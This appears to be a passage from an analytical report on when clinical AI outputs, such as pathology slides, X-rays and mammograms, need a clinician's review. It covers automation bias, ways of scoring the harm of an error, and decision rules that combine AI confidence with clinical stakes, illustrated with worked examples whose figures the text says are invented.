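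*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) gives more evidence that AI and radiologists make different mistakes, though in this study the AI checked the radiologists' work. Commercial software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' written reports and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software company dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as relevant findings that the original reports had missed. They were 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung.

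That is about one confirmed miss in 700 X-rays. The true number may be higher, because the company's radiologist spent about three seconds on each flagged image and nobody rechecked the dismissed ones. The study doesn't show how often radiologists would catch the AI's misses, but the hospitals' radiologists did reject three of the 47 findings because earlier scans showed the same thing unchanged. Neither the company's radiologist nor, apparently, the software had those scans. A clinician who knows something the AI doesn't can correct it even if the AI is better at reading images.

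Physicians may also help in complex diagnosis. The trade article *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved generative models' answers on difficult cases.

### Should the clinician decide first?

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and the others 82%, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. The advantage of seeing the AI first was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, at 9 points. A review of 52 clinical studies by Peng Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging first (abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*).

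One would expect this if the AI is usually right, because people who see its answer early are more likely to adopt it. But an override is meant for the rare cases when a confident AI is wrong, and in those cases the same tendency to agree does harm.

Deciding first has its own drawback because people cling to their first answer. In six of Campagner's seven studies, clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice more often than they gave up a right one for wrong advice. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong, and clinicians failed to correct their answer in 93 of them. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this result may overstate how well clinicians resist bad advice.

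The clinician and the AI each need to reach an answer before seeing the other's. When Everett's AI gave the second opinion, it had already received the physician's answers. Its list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has read the clinician's answer is a weaker check on it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

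Jia and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's reasons, but the evidence that this helps is mixed at best. Chanda's physicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its citations. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier trial in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But explanations that only made people agree more often would produce the same gain with any AI that is mostly right, and would make its confident errors harder to catch.

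### Which kinds of review lower q?

An independent read has the strongest case as a check on confident errors, provided that the reviewer can't simply drop a disagreement after seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could have a clinician read the slide without seeing the AI's answer and send any conflict to a third reader, as breast screening programmes do when two radiologists disagree. In Campagner's seven studies, the clinicians' first answers conflicted with between 33% and 78% of the AI's errors, and a third reader would have had the chance to correct all of those. The clinicians' first answers also conflicted with 14–29% of the AI's right answers, so the third reader would have to review many cases the AI got right. Such conflicts would probably be less common in practice, because routine cases are probably easier than the ones researchers choose for experiments.

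An assisted read usually lowers q compared with a clinician working alone. Compared with the AI alone, it seems to help mainly when clinicians are at least about as good as the AI. When the AI is clearly stronger, an assisted read may well raise the error rate, though it can still reduce harm for all-clears.

None of the studies reviewed here tested sign-off of finished AI reports or review limited to outputs that were both confident and critical. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI up to October 2025. Most were about interpreting diagnostic tests, and Strong, Rogers and colleagues report that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

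The missing study matters because errors were common in the experiments on automation bias. The AI's advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and for half of the cases in Qazi's flawed set. If reviewers saw only confident outputs, perhaps one in a hundred would be wrong, and a pathologist who has just agreed with the AI 99 times may examine the next slide less carefully. A trial at that error rate would need about 10,000 reviewed outputs to include 100 errors. A laboratory could get some evidence sooner by taking archived slides that the AI had misclassified with high confidence, slipping one or two a week into the ordinary queue, and counting how many of the errors reviewers caught.

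## How can clinical criticality be scored?

A hospital that wants clinicians to check its most critical AI outputs must identify those outputs before anyone knows whether the AI is right. It must also do this without having a clinician read each case, since the AI is supposed to reduce that work.

### Five parts, two estimates

Five things determine how much harm a wrong output does. For a biopsy that the AI wrongly calls normal, they are:

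- Severity: missing a cancer is far worse than missing mild inflammation.
- Reversibility: treatment can often settle inflammation months later, but may not cure a cancer that has spread in the meantime.
- Time before harm: a small polyp may take years to become dangerous.
- The chance that a later step catches the error: another biopsy may show the disease, or symptoms may bring the patient back.
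- The patient's vulnerability: untreated colitis is more dangerous in someone who is already frail.

A designer can score criticality by estimating the harm if nobody catches an error in time and the chance that nobody does, then multiplying the two. The result is a rough value for L, the harm of an error in the expected-harm calculation. It is slightly too low, because even an error that somebody catches can delay the patient's treatment by a few weeks. The two estimates cover all five parts of criticality, since reversibility and vulnerability both affect how bad the harm gets, while time matters mainly because it gives somebody a chance to notice the error. Because the parts overlap, this works better than rating each one from 1 to 5 and adding up the ratings.

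### What existing scales offer

Regulators, hospitals and professional bodies already grade medical harm and risk in several ways. None of their scales was designed to route individual cases to AI or human review, but most contain something useful.

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from an international forum of device regulators, sorts medical software into four categories, with IV the highest.

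| State of the patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. The columns show how much human judgment comes between the software's output and the patient's care, which is a crude measure of the chance that somebody catches an error. For example, software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, but software that supplies pictures and measurements to a clinician who makes the diagnosis is in category III.

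The grid rates a product's intended use, though, and a product with several uses gets the highest category that applies. COBIx is used to detect cancer among other things, so every slide it analyzes would presumably fall in category IV. The grid also ranks treatment above prediction, which produces some odd results. For example, IMDRF puts sound therapy for tinnitus in category III but software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease in category II.

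England's health service has two clinical safety standards for software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions to 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page invited views on improving them until September 11, 2026. Safety teams rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. The NHS severity table is useful because it ties each level to an outcome, such as death, permanent incapacity, or a severe injury from which the patient should soon recover. But the level also depends on how many patients are harmed. One death is "major" and only several deaths are "catastrophic", so a single missed cancer could never reach the top level. This scale makes sense for a software fault that affects a whole hospital, but it is less suited to a decision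 about one person's biopsy.

The likelihood scale in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* runs from "very low" (negligible) to "very high" (almost certain). A designer who used it to score criticality would have to rate the chance that an AI error leads to harm, not the chance of the error itself, which the calculation already includes as p.

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method that hospitals adopted from engineering, has the same overlap. A team lists the ways a process could fail, rates how severe each failure would be, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. The detection rating is worth including in a criticality score because few other scales have one. The score should leave out the occurrence rating because it is another version of p.

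The US medication-error index has nine categories, from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). It usefully separates errors that reached the patient from those that didn't, and harmful errors from harmless ones. But it grades outcomes, which depend partly on luck. The same tenfold overdose could be a B if a nurse catches it before the patient receives it, or an I if nobody does and the patient dies. A criticality score is assigned before the outcome is known, so it has to average over both possibilities.

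An American College of Radiology working group sorted important findings by whether the radiologist should tell the treating clinician within minutes, hours or days. This is a practical way to rate the time before harm, but it applies only to findings, so it can't rate a scan that the AI calls normal.

### Laboratories already do something similar

For years, hospital laboratories have released many routine blood results without a person checking each one, a practice called autoverification. Software compares each result with set limits and the patient's previous results, and checks for warnings from the analyser. If it finds no problem, the result goes straight to the ward. Laboratories can also set the rules to hold critical values, such as a potassium level high enough to stop the heart, until a member of staff has reviewed them.

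Holding every critical value is a hard gate, since it applies however reliable the analyser is. It is easier to defend than most hard gates for AI because laboratory staff can get new evidence by checking the sample and running the test again, while a pathologist who rereads a digital slide only gives a second opinion on the same evidence.

But a gate on critical values can't catch a result that is wrongly normal. If red blood cells burst in the tube, they leak potassium, which can make a dangerously low level appear normal. Laboratory analysers can measure how many cells have burst, and software can hold the sample if too many have. The software can also hold a normal result that is implausibly different from the previous day's, because someone may have put the wrong patient's name on the tube. Both checks are based on evidence that the result may be wrong, while the gate is based only on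 how alarming the result is.

### Why a "normal" result looks harmless

An output's criticality is how much is at stake if it is right. "Cancer" is highly critical, and "normal" is hardly critical because nothing needs to happen next. This differs from how much is at stake if the output is wrong, because a wrong "normal" often does more harm than a wrong "cancer".

Jia and colleagues switch between the two. Their design question is how much each output affects patient care, and they give abnormal predictions as an example of those with "more criticality", yet the error they fear most is a wrong "normal". A designer who took the question literally would give "normal" a low score and release it without human review.

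A harm-weighted score can still hide how serious a missed finding was. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) scores AI-written chest X-ray reports by weighting each abnormal finding at 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it isn't urgent but would change the patient's care, 0.25 if it is only worth recording, and 0 if it is benign or expected. The weights take into account the patient's age and the reason for the scan, so a calcified aorta gets no weight at 75 but may count at 25. The final score is credit for correct findings minus penalties for invented ones, divided by the total weight of the findings actually present. A report that just says "normal" earns no credit and no penalties, so it scores 0 whether it missed a harmless extra rib or a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill within minutes.

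Baharoon and colleagues chose that zero because a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds findings to it. Scoring this way is reasonable for measuring how much editing a draft saves, but a hospital shouldn't use it to decide which reports may go out without human review. Their separate count of weighted errors does distinguish the rib from the pneumothorax.

Benchmarks that count omissions avoid the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking or omitting them. Advice from 20 language models and four clinical AI tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of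 cases. *IatroBench* (2026) also scores language models separately for harm by omission, from 0 to 4.

To rate an error, a designer needs a value for each combination of the AI's output and the truth. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (Chhetri, Baitullah and Das, 2026) gives an example from road safety. When the software classifies a crash as "no injury", the penalty is 0 if that is true, 1 if somebody had a minor or moderate injury, and 5 if somebody was killed or badly hurt. The designer can then average these penalties, weighting each by how likely it is to apply.

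IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, because there is no agreed way to estimate it, and then estimating the chance of harm from other factors. For a criticality score, that means assuming the output is wrong and working out what would follow.

It also recommends categorising risk before adding safeguards, to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose a pathologist checks every "cancer" report, so a wrong one rarely does harm. A designer who counted that check as a later step that could catch errors would give the report a low criticality, conclude that it didn't need a pathologist and remove the check that made it safe. The chance of catching an error should therefore include only steps that will happen regardless of the criticality score.

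### What would missed abnormalities have done to patients?

In *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, Evans and Snead (2024) argue that developers should grade AI errors by their effect on patients. They suggest grading the effect either by severity, from none to severe, or by type, such as a delayed diagnosis or a missed treatment. They cite a study of human pathologists that found 87 errors in prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients. Only 15 of those errors would definitely have changed the patient's care.

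Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, assessed the consequences of errors by IGUANA, the algorithm that the York paper cites for COBIx's development. In a set of 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, IGUANA classified 220 abnormal slides as normal, about a tenth of all the abnormal ones. Clinicians used the patients' records to judge what would have happened if no pathologist had looked at the slides. They used a Royal College of Pathologists scale designed for reviewing pathologists' mistakes, and could assess 129 cases in full.

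| Level of harm | What it means for a missed abnormality | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on care | 114 |
| Minimal | Delay of less than three months | 10 |
| Minor | Delay of more than three months | 3 |
| Moderate | Moderate illness because of the delay | 1 |
| Major | Severe illness, loss of an organ's function, or death | 1 |

So 88% of the cases would have involved no harm. The most common reasons were that other biopsies showed the disease (40 instances) and that the missed growth was a low-risk polyp that needed no further action after removal (39). If each slide had been the patient's only one, 57% of the misses would have done some harm. A hospital should therefore score the whole case rather than the slide.

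The results don't show that a wrong "normal" is safe. With one case of major harm in 129, the true rate could be nearly 4%, and the study included no separate analysis of slides that IGUANA had confidently called normal. Histofy's co-founders Graham and Snead are among the paper's authors.

COBIx's main safeguard also has a gap. Five of the 15 harmful cases involved microscopic colitis, an inflammation that causes chronic watery diarrhoea but usually leaves the colon looking normal through the endoscope. The safeguard sends a "normal" slide to a pathologist only when the endoscopy was abnormal, so it would miss most cases of this kind. Symptoms would be a better warning, so the rule could also send a pathologist any "normal" slide from a patient with long-standing diarrhoea.

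### One biopsy, scored step by step

Suppose a 70-year-old man has been bleeding from the bowel. The endoscopist sees an ulcerated patch and takes one biopsy. The AI classifies the biopsy as normal with a confidence of 0.99. The figures below are invented.

1. Identify the possible error. The output is "normal", so the only possible error is a missed abnormality.
2. Assume that the output is wrong, and list what the slide could contain. Given the man's age and the ulcer, say a 20% chance of cancer, 60% of inflammation that needs treatment and 20% of something that needs none.
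3. Estimate the harm of each if nobody catches it in time, allowing for reversibility and the patient's health.
4. Estimate the chance that nobody does. There are no other biopsies, but the endoscopist saw the ulcer and may well repeat the test.
5. Multiply across each row and add up the results.

| Missed condition | Share of wrong "normals" | Harm if nobody catches it | Chance nobody does | Contribution to L |
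|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20% | 100,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Inflammation | 60% | 2,000 | 50% | 600 |
| Nothing that needs treatment | 20% | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6,600 |

If the colon had looked normal, a wrong "normal" would be much less likely to have missed cancer, with the chance perhaps 1% for cancer and 59% for inflammation. But the endoscopist would also have less reason to doubt the result, so the chance that nobody catches the error might rise to 80% for both conditions. L would then be 800 for cancer plus 944 for inflammation, or about 1,740.

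The AI's output and confidence are the same in both versions, so a score based on them alone would also be the same. The ulcer makes a wrong "normal" about four times as harmful, but it has a much larger effect on the chance that the "normal" is wrong, which rose nearly seventyfold in the earlier example about COBIx's endoscopy check. An abnormal endoscopy can legitimately affect both p and L, but a designer who then adds points because it conflicts with the AI's "normal" is counting the ulcer again.

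The fourth step usually has the least evidence behind it. A hospital could improve on a guess by reviewing its past errors, as Evans and colleagues did, and counting how many someone caught in time.

### Do raters agree?

A criticality score needs a judgement of how much an action matters. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' benchmark agreed on this much less clearly than on whether an action was right. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, and their ratings were "concordant" 95.5% of the time. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant with one another, although they mean that omitting the action would do mild, moderate and severe harm respectively.

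Agreement was worse in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), where 12 reviewers, five of them doctors, judged whether errors planted in AI answers could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors and agreed on 69%. They answered yes about 80% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would have agreed on about 68%. Leaving out four vague kinds of error, such as overconfidence, raised agreement to 84%. The reviewers agreed strongly on some concrete errors, including wrong doses.

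Varying definitions make it harder to score criticality consistently. Evans and Snead cite a review of 116 studies of pathologists' errors that found 81 different definitions of a major discrepancy. A hospital will probably get more consistent scores by asking for facts ("Would this delay treatment by more than three months?") than by asking how critical a case is.

### The fault in multiplying ranks

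Ranks on a harm scale show which outcome is worse, but not by how much, so multiplying them, as in failure mode and effects analysis, can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose one error has severity 4 and a rating of 2 for the chance that nobody catches it, and another has 3 for both. The products are 8 and 9, so the second error looks slightly worse. But if severity 4 stands for 10,000 units of harm and severity 3 for 1,000, and the ratings of 2 and 3 stand for chances of 20% and 50%, the expected harms are 2,000 and 500 units. The first error is then four times as bad.

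Averages have the same weakness. If the five levels of harm in the IGUANA study are scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the one case of major harm makes up 17% of the total score. If they are scored 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it makes up 88%. The clinicians' ratings are the same in both cases, but a developer would reach quite different conclusions about which errors to fix first.

Choosing numbers directly, as in the biopsy example, makes the judgement visible, though no easier. Baharoon and colleagues' weights, for instance, imply that missing two lung nodules is as bad as missing one tension pneumothorax. A radiologist can dispute that claim much more easily than a product of ranks.

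### If every case is critical

Almost any all-clear could miss something terrible, so people who score criticality by the worst possible outcome will rate nearly every case critical. A hard gate would then send nearly every case to clinicians, and the score would be useless for deciding which cases need human review.

*RadMatch* (2026) suggests how much raters can overestimate clinical significance. Its developers planted errors in radiology reports, intending every one to be clinically significant, but radiologists who didn't know this judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. These were mostly false alarms, so the figure might be lower for misses, but the IGUANA study found a similar gap between the misses that could have done harm in isolation and those that would have done harm in context.

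Requiring several raters to agree limits inflated severity scores but can make the scores too low. Wu and colleagues considered severity ratings noisy, so they counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did. If each physician independently recognised 80% of the truly severe errors, all three would agree on only about half of them. Undercounting severe errors is cautious in a benchmark that reports how often AI does severe harm, but it is dangerous in a safety gate because critical decisions could skip human review.

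Ranking cases may be better than labeling them. If pathologists have time to recheck 50 "normal" slides a week, they can choose the 50 with the highest scores, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change which slides those are. The laboratory can test the ranking by checking whether discovered errors with high scores did more harm than those with low scores.

### Who should set the scale?

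Scoring criticality involves questions of fact, such as how often a wrong "normal" hides a cancer and how often somebody catches the error. Pathologists and endoscopists can help answer these, along with data from the hospital's records. How bad a year of untreated colitis is compared with an unnecessary operation is a question of value, and patients have at least as good a claim to answer it as clinicians do, but they are often left out. Lay members helped with the original IGUANA study, but not with grading its errors.

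Developers know their software's weaknesses best, but they shouldn't make the final decision on scores, because low scores let their product do more on its own. Clinicians who might be blamed for a miss have an incentive to give high scores. Jia and colleagues want developers and clinicians to write the delegation rules together, which may balance these incentives but leaves patients out. Graders should preferably not know how the AI performed. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists and a trainee graded every wrong answer to 169 questions without that knowledge.

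The values should also be able to differ between clinics. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology company Harrison.ai, describes severity weights that can be adjusted for each site, with more emphasis on acute findings in emergency care and on precise measurement in cancer follow-up. This is sensible as long as the hospital decides the settings and records any changes. Otherwise, someone could reduce a backlog by lowering the weights.

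No committee can score thousands of cases a week, so software will have to apply the scale. For the biopsy, a few fields from the endoscopy report and the referral might be enough. Where the facts are in free text, a language model could apply the scale, as GPT-5.2 does in CRIMSON, following a guideline that radiologists helped write. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has a panel of language models judge harm in place of physicians. Using a model to apply a written scale is easier to check than letting it decide what counts as harm. Either way, the criticality score is another AI output that can be wrong, and if the model overlooks the ulcer in the endoscopy report, the slide will look safe to release.

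## How can criticality and confidence be combined in one rule?

Once a hospital has rough estimates of L, the harm of an error, and p, the chance of one, it needs a rule that uses them to choose between autonomous AI and human review. The usual candidate rules give the same result in easy cases but differ when the AI is fairly confident and the stakes are high, which is the situation the York proposal addresses.

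### Five rules

| Rule | A clinician reviews the case if |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 1 − p < t |
| Hard gate or low confidence | L ≥ G, or 1 − p < t |
| Sliding threshold | 1 − p < t(L), where t(L) rises with L |
| Product | pL > k |
| Net benefit of review | (p − q)L − r > 0 |

Here t is a confidence cut-off, G is the level of the gate and k is a cut-off for expected harm. A calibrated confidence score equals 1 − p. As before, q is the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, and r is the cost of a review. The last rule is the expected-harm condition with all terms moved to one side.

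The product and net-benefit rules also set sliding thresholds. The product rule requires a confidence of at least 1 − k/L, and the net-benefit rule requires at least 1 − q − r/L. As L grows, the product rule's threshold approaches 1, making it almost a hard gate, while the net-benefit threshold never exceeds 1 − q.

### Four cases

Suppose q is 0.01 and r is 20. The confidence cut-off is 0.95, the gate is at L = 50,000 and the product cut-off is 50. The sliding threshold is 0.95 for L below 10,000 and 0.99 for L of 10,000 or more. All four cases are invented.

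| Case | p | L | Confidence alone | Gate or low confidence | Sliding threshold | Product (pL) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1,000 | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone (20) | AI alone (−10) |
| B | 0.10 | 1,000 | Review | Review | Review | Review (100) | Review (70) |
| C | 0.02 | 100,000 | AI alone | Review | Review | Review (2,000) | Review (980) |
| D | 0.005 | 100,000 | AI alone | Review | AI alone | Review (500) | AI alone (−520) |
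| Total expected harm | | | 2,550 | 2,090 | 1,570 | 2,090 | 1,570 |

A rule based on confidence alone treats A and C identically, although an error in C would do a hundred times as much harm. The gate corrects that, but it also sends D to a clinician who is twice as likely to be wrong as the AI. The gate's total is only slightly better than the 2,100 from reviewing all four cases.

The sliding threshold does as well as the net benefit, but only because its upper level, 0.99, happens to match 1 − q. At 0.999 it would have sent D to review too. Anyone who sets the top of a sliding threshold is therefore implicitly guessing how often reviewers are wrong.

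These totals assume that an error does the same harm whoever makes it. If D were an all-clear, review might be worthwhile after all, and the net-benefit rule would need separate figures for misses and false alarms.

### Designs that use confidence alone

Many published designs have no term for L. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, pass questions, including medical exam questions, from a small language model to a larger one and then to a person. They choose the cut-offs that minimise

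P(error without deferral) + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × P(deferral).

The design counts every error as 1, so it would again treat cases A and C the same. It also estimates how uncertain each confidence score is, and sends a case with a very uncertain score straight to a person. This second test is useful because a score of 80% can rest on plenty of similar cases or be little more than a guess.

The crash-record study by Chhetri and colleagues shows that confidence may indicate little about severity. Holding back the fifth of records with the lowest confidence (144 of 718) for possible human review caught only 16 of the 73 fatal or severe crashes. Picking 144 records at random would have caught about 15.

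Clinicians, too, seem to consider both the AI's confidence and the stakes. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Most would not permit autonomous prescribing unless low-confidence cases went to a clinician. Refilling low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off had 23.5% support for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. Support was about 5% or less for high-risk refills and all new prescriptions.

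### SA-ROC: a separate promise for each kind of output

SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic) is a way of setting two cut-offs from targets that clinicians can understand. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, describe it for an AI that scores each patient from 0 to 1:

1. Clinicians choose how often a positive output must be right, say 95%, and how often a negative one must be right, say 99%.
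2. The software sorts past local cases by score. It finds the lowest cut-off at which the cases above it meet the positive target, and the highest cut-off at which the cases below it meet the negative target.
3. New patients above the upper cut-off are "ruled in" and those below the lower one are "ruled out", both without review. Everyone between them is in the grey zone and goes to a clinician.

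This is a confidence rule that allows different stakes for a wrong "cancer" and a wrong "normal". Those stakes are the same for every patient unless the hospital sets separate targets for separate groups.

Kim and colleagues compared two mammography programs on 1,000 past examinations, 40% of which showed cancer. One program was better overall at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts, which is the usual measure of performance. But when the programs were set to miss no cancers, it could rule out cancer in only 167 women, compared with 290 for the other, so a hospital that chose it would have automated fewer examinations.

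The "100%" in this result rests on no misses among 290 women, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1 in 100. Even that figure is optimistic, because the cut-off was set on the same examinations so that no cancer fell below it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs this strict depend on a few extreme scores. Both targets also depend on how common the disease is, so a screening programme, where the cancer rate is far below 40%, would have to recalculate them.

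A subtler weakness is that each target applies only to the average across a whole zone. Suppose 900 patients with very low scores are all healthy, and 10 of the next 100 have cancer. The AI can rule out cancer in all 1,000 and be right 99% of the time, even though it is wrong about one in ten of the patients nearest the cut-off. Under a net-benefit rule, those 100 would be assessed separately and probably sent to a clinician.

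Kim and colleagues also report that radiologists were least accurate on the women whom the AI ruled out most confidently, mainly because they raised false alarms. This result is less informative than it seems at the 100% setting because, by construction, none of those women had cancer, so a false alarm was the only mistake a radiologist could make.

SA-ROC can also choose its cut-offs based on a value assigned to each outcome. When Kim and colleagues set these values to make a missed cancer unacceptable, the program stopped ruling anyone out and deferred everything except its most certain positives. This is equivalent to using a very large L in the product rule, and in practice it is a hard gate that stops the AI from giving all-clears on its own.

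A grey zone also doesn't guarantee that the clinician does better there than the AI. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which also uses mammography data, finds that when the AI reads much better than the radiologist, dividing cases between them can outperform the radiologist alone even if no way of dividing them outperforms the AI alone.

### Either-or rules

An either-or rule combines a gate with a confidence threshold, and either one can trigger human review. For example, an AI agent, which takes actions as well as giving answers, might have to consult a person when its confidence is low or the action can't be undone.

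*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which a person supervises AI agents, has a more refined gate with no confidence score. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page: the agent goes ahead.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

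A hospital could borrow the middle category by reserving the gate for a short list of decisions that always need a clinician, letting the AI handle a list of trivial ones, and weighing p, L and q only for the rest.

The case for a gate is stronger in agent engineering than in diagnosis. When an agent asks whether to send an email, q is close to zero because the user is the authority on what they want, whereas a pathologist can be wrong about whether a slide contains cancer.

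The bowel-biopsy example from Jia and colleagues also uses an either-or rule. A slide goes to a pathologist if the AI's output is abnormal, its confidence is low, or the endoscopy was abnormal.

Adding a condition to such a rule can only increase the number of reviews. If three independent conditions each apply to 20% of cases, 49% of cases will go to a clinician. People are tempted to add a condition after every incident and find it much harder to argue for removing one.

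### Asking a stronger model before a person

Some designs try to reduce p before involving a clinician. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose four tiers. Cheap models sort incoming material, mid-range models screen it, the strongest models examine the doubtful or risky cases, and people see only cases that are still unresolved or have very high stakes. They worry that a mid-range model that sends doubtful cases directly to people will overwhelm them with false alarms.

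Suppose using the stronger model adds 1 to the expected harm, on the same scale as r. If its agreement with the answer in case B lowers p from 0.10 to 0.02, review is no longer worthwhile. The expected harm is then 21, compared with 30 if a clinician reviews the case immediately. If the stronger model lowers p in case C from 0.02 to 0.008, review is not worthwhile there either, because the expected harm is 801 without it and 1,020 with immediate review.

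A critical case can therefore go without human review if p is low enough. But the saving depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first, and a designer who wrongly assumes this will set p far too low. Zabolotnii and colleagues argue for their design but don't test it against a simpler one.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), in which groups of AI agents check one another on medical safety tasks, uses another "or" rule to move cases between tiers. A case goes up a tier if any single agent or the group as a whole flags it. But an optional setting lets the higher tier reject the case and send it back. That rejection can also be wrong, so for a critical case it should have to meet the same standard as the original output.

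### Careful Judge: a guarantee about the average

A more ambitious confidence rule comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*. Their system, CARE, makes yes-or-no decisions, learns from each human answer and promises to keep the final error rate below a chosen tolerance. It works roughly as follows:

1. Correct the AI's probability, using earlier cases in which people disagreed with it. Similar cases get similar corrections.
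2. Calculate how confident the corrected answer must be to stay within the tolerance. This uses a form of conformal prediction, and the bar is higher for cases on which versions of the model disagree.
3. If the confidence is below the bar, ask a person and use that answer.
4. Ask a person about some other cases too, because the answers would be especially informative.
5. Use the answers to improve the corrections and the bar.

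CARE needed 25–81% fewer human answers than the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with. On videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, while a standard conformal method sent 57.1%. The other tests covered driving, hate speech and robots' use of tools, and none of the tests was clinical.

Like other conformal guarantees, CARE's holds only on average. It also weights all errors equally, so CARE could meet a 5% error limit while making most of its errors on critical cases. In the driving data, its average error rate stayed below 5% in each of six types of situation, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for each type.

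Zhang and colleagues also assume that the human is always right, so an "error" means a disagreement with the reviewer. If clinicians are wrong 1% of the time, more than one patient in a thousand could get a wrong decision even with a tolerance of 0.1%.

A hospital could narrow the first gap by running the method separately for each band of criticality, with a stricter tolerance for the higher bands. This would produce a sliding threshold with a guarantee for each band. Each band would need enough human answers, and the most critical one is likely to have the fewest.

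### One review slot

Suppose the clinician has time to review only one of the four cases. If they choose by confidence alone, they will review B, which has the lowest confidence, for a net benefit of 70. Choosing by net benefit would lead them to review C instead, for a net benefit of 980.

The product rule also picks C. With a second slot, it would add D, where review is likely to make things worse, while net benefit would add B. The either-or rule is worse than the product rule because it flags B, C and D without ranking them. If D happens to be reviewed first, the total expected harm is 3,140, more than the 2,620 with no review.

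When reviews differ in length, benefit per minute is the useful measure. Before counting the clinician's time, reviewing C removes 1,000 units of expected harm and reviewing B removes 90. If C takes an hour and B takes two minutes, reviewing thirty cases like B would remove 2,700 units in the same hour.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers in much the same way. Translated into the symbols used here, their score is

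p × c × L ÷ r,

where c reflects how readily a reviewer can correct the error. If review never spoils a right answer, pc equals p − q, and the score is simply the benefit of a review divided by its cost.

A test compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by the full score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Both rankings selected almost the same number of wrong answers for review, but the full score selected about 102 that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

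Despite this gain, the full score left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, which would matter in medicine. This happened because the most serious errors were often hard to fix. In one run, every answer that had overstated its scope stayed below the cut-off. Park and colleagues planted the errors and assigned c by type, so the test shows how the formula behaves, not what human reviewers can do. Still, a critical case with a low c may need something other than review, such as another biopsy when a pathologist can't settle the matter by looking at the slide again.

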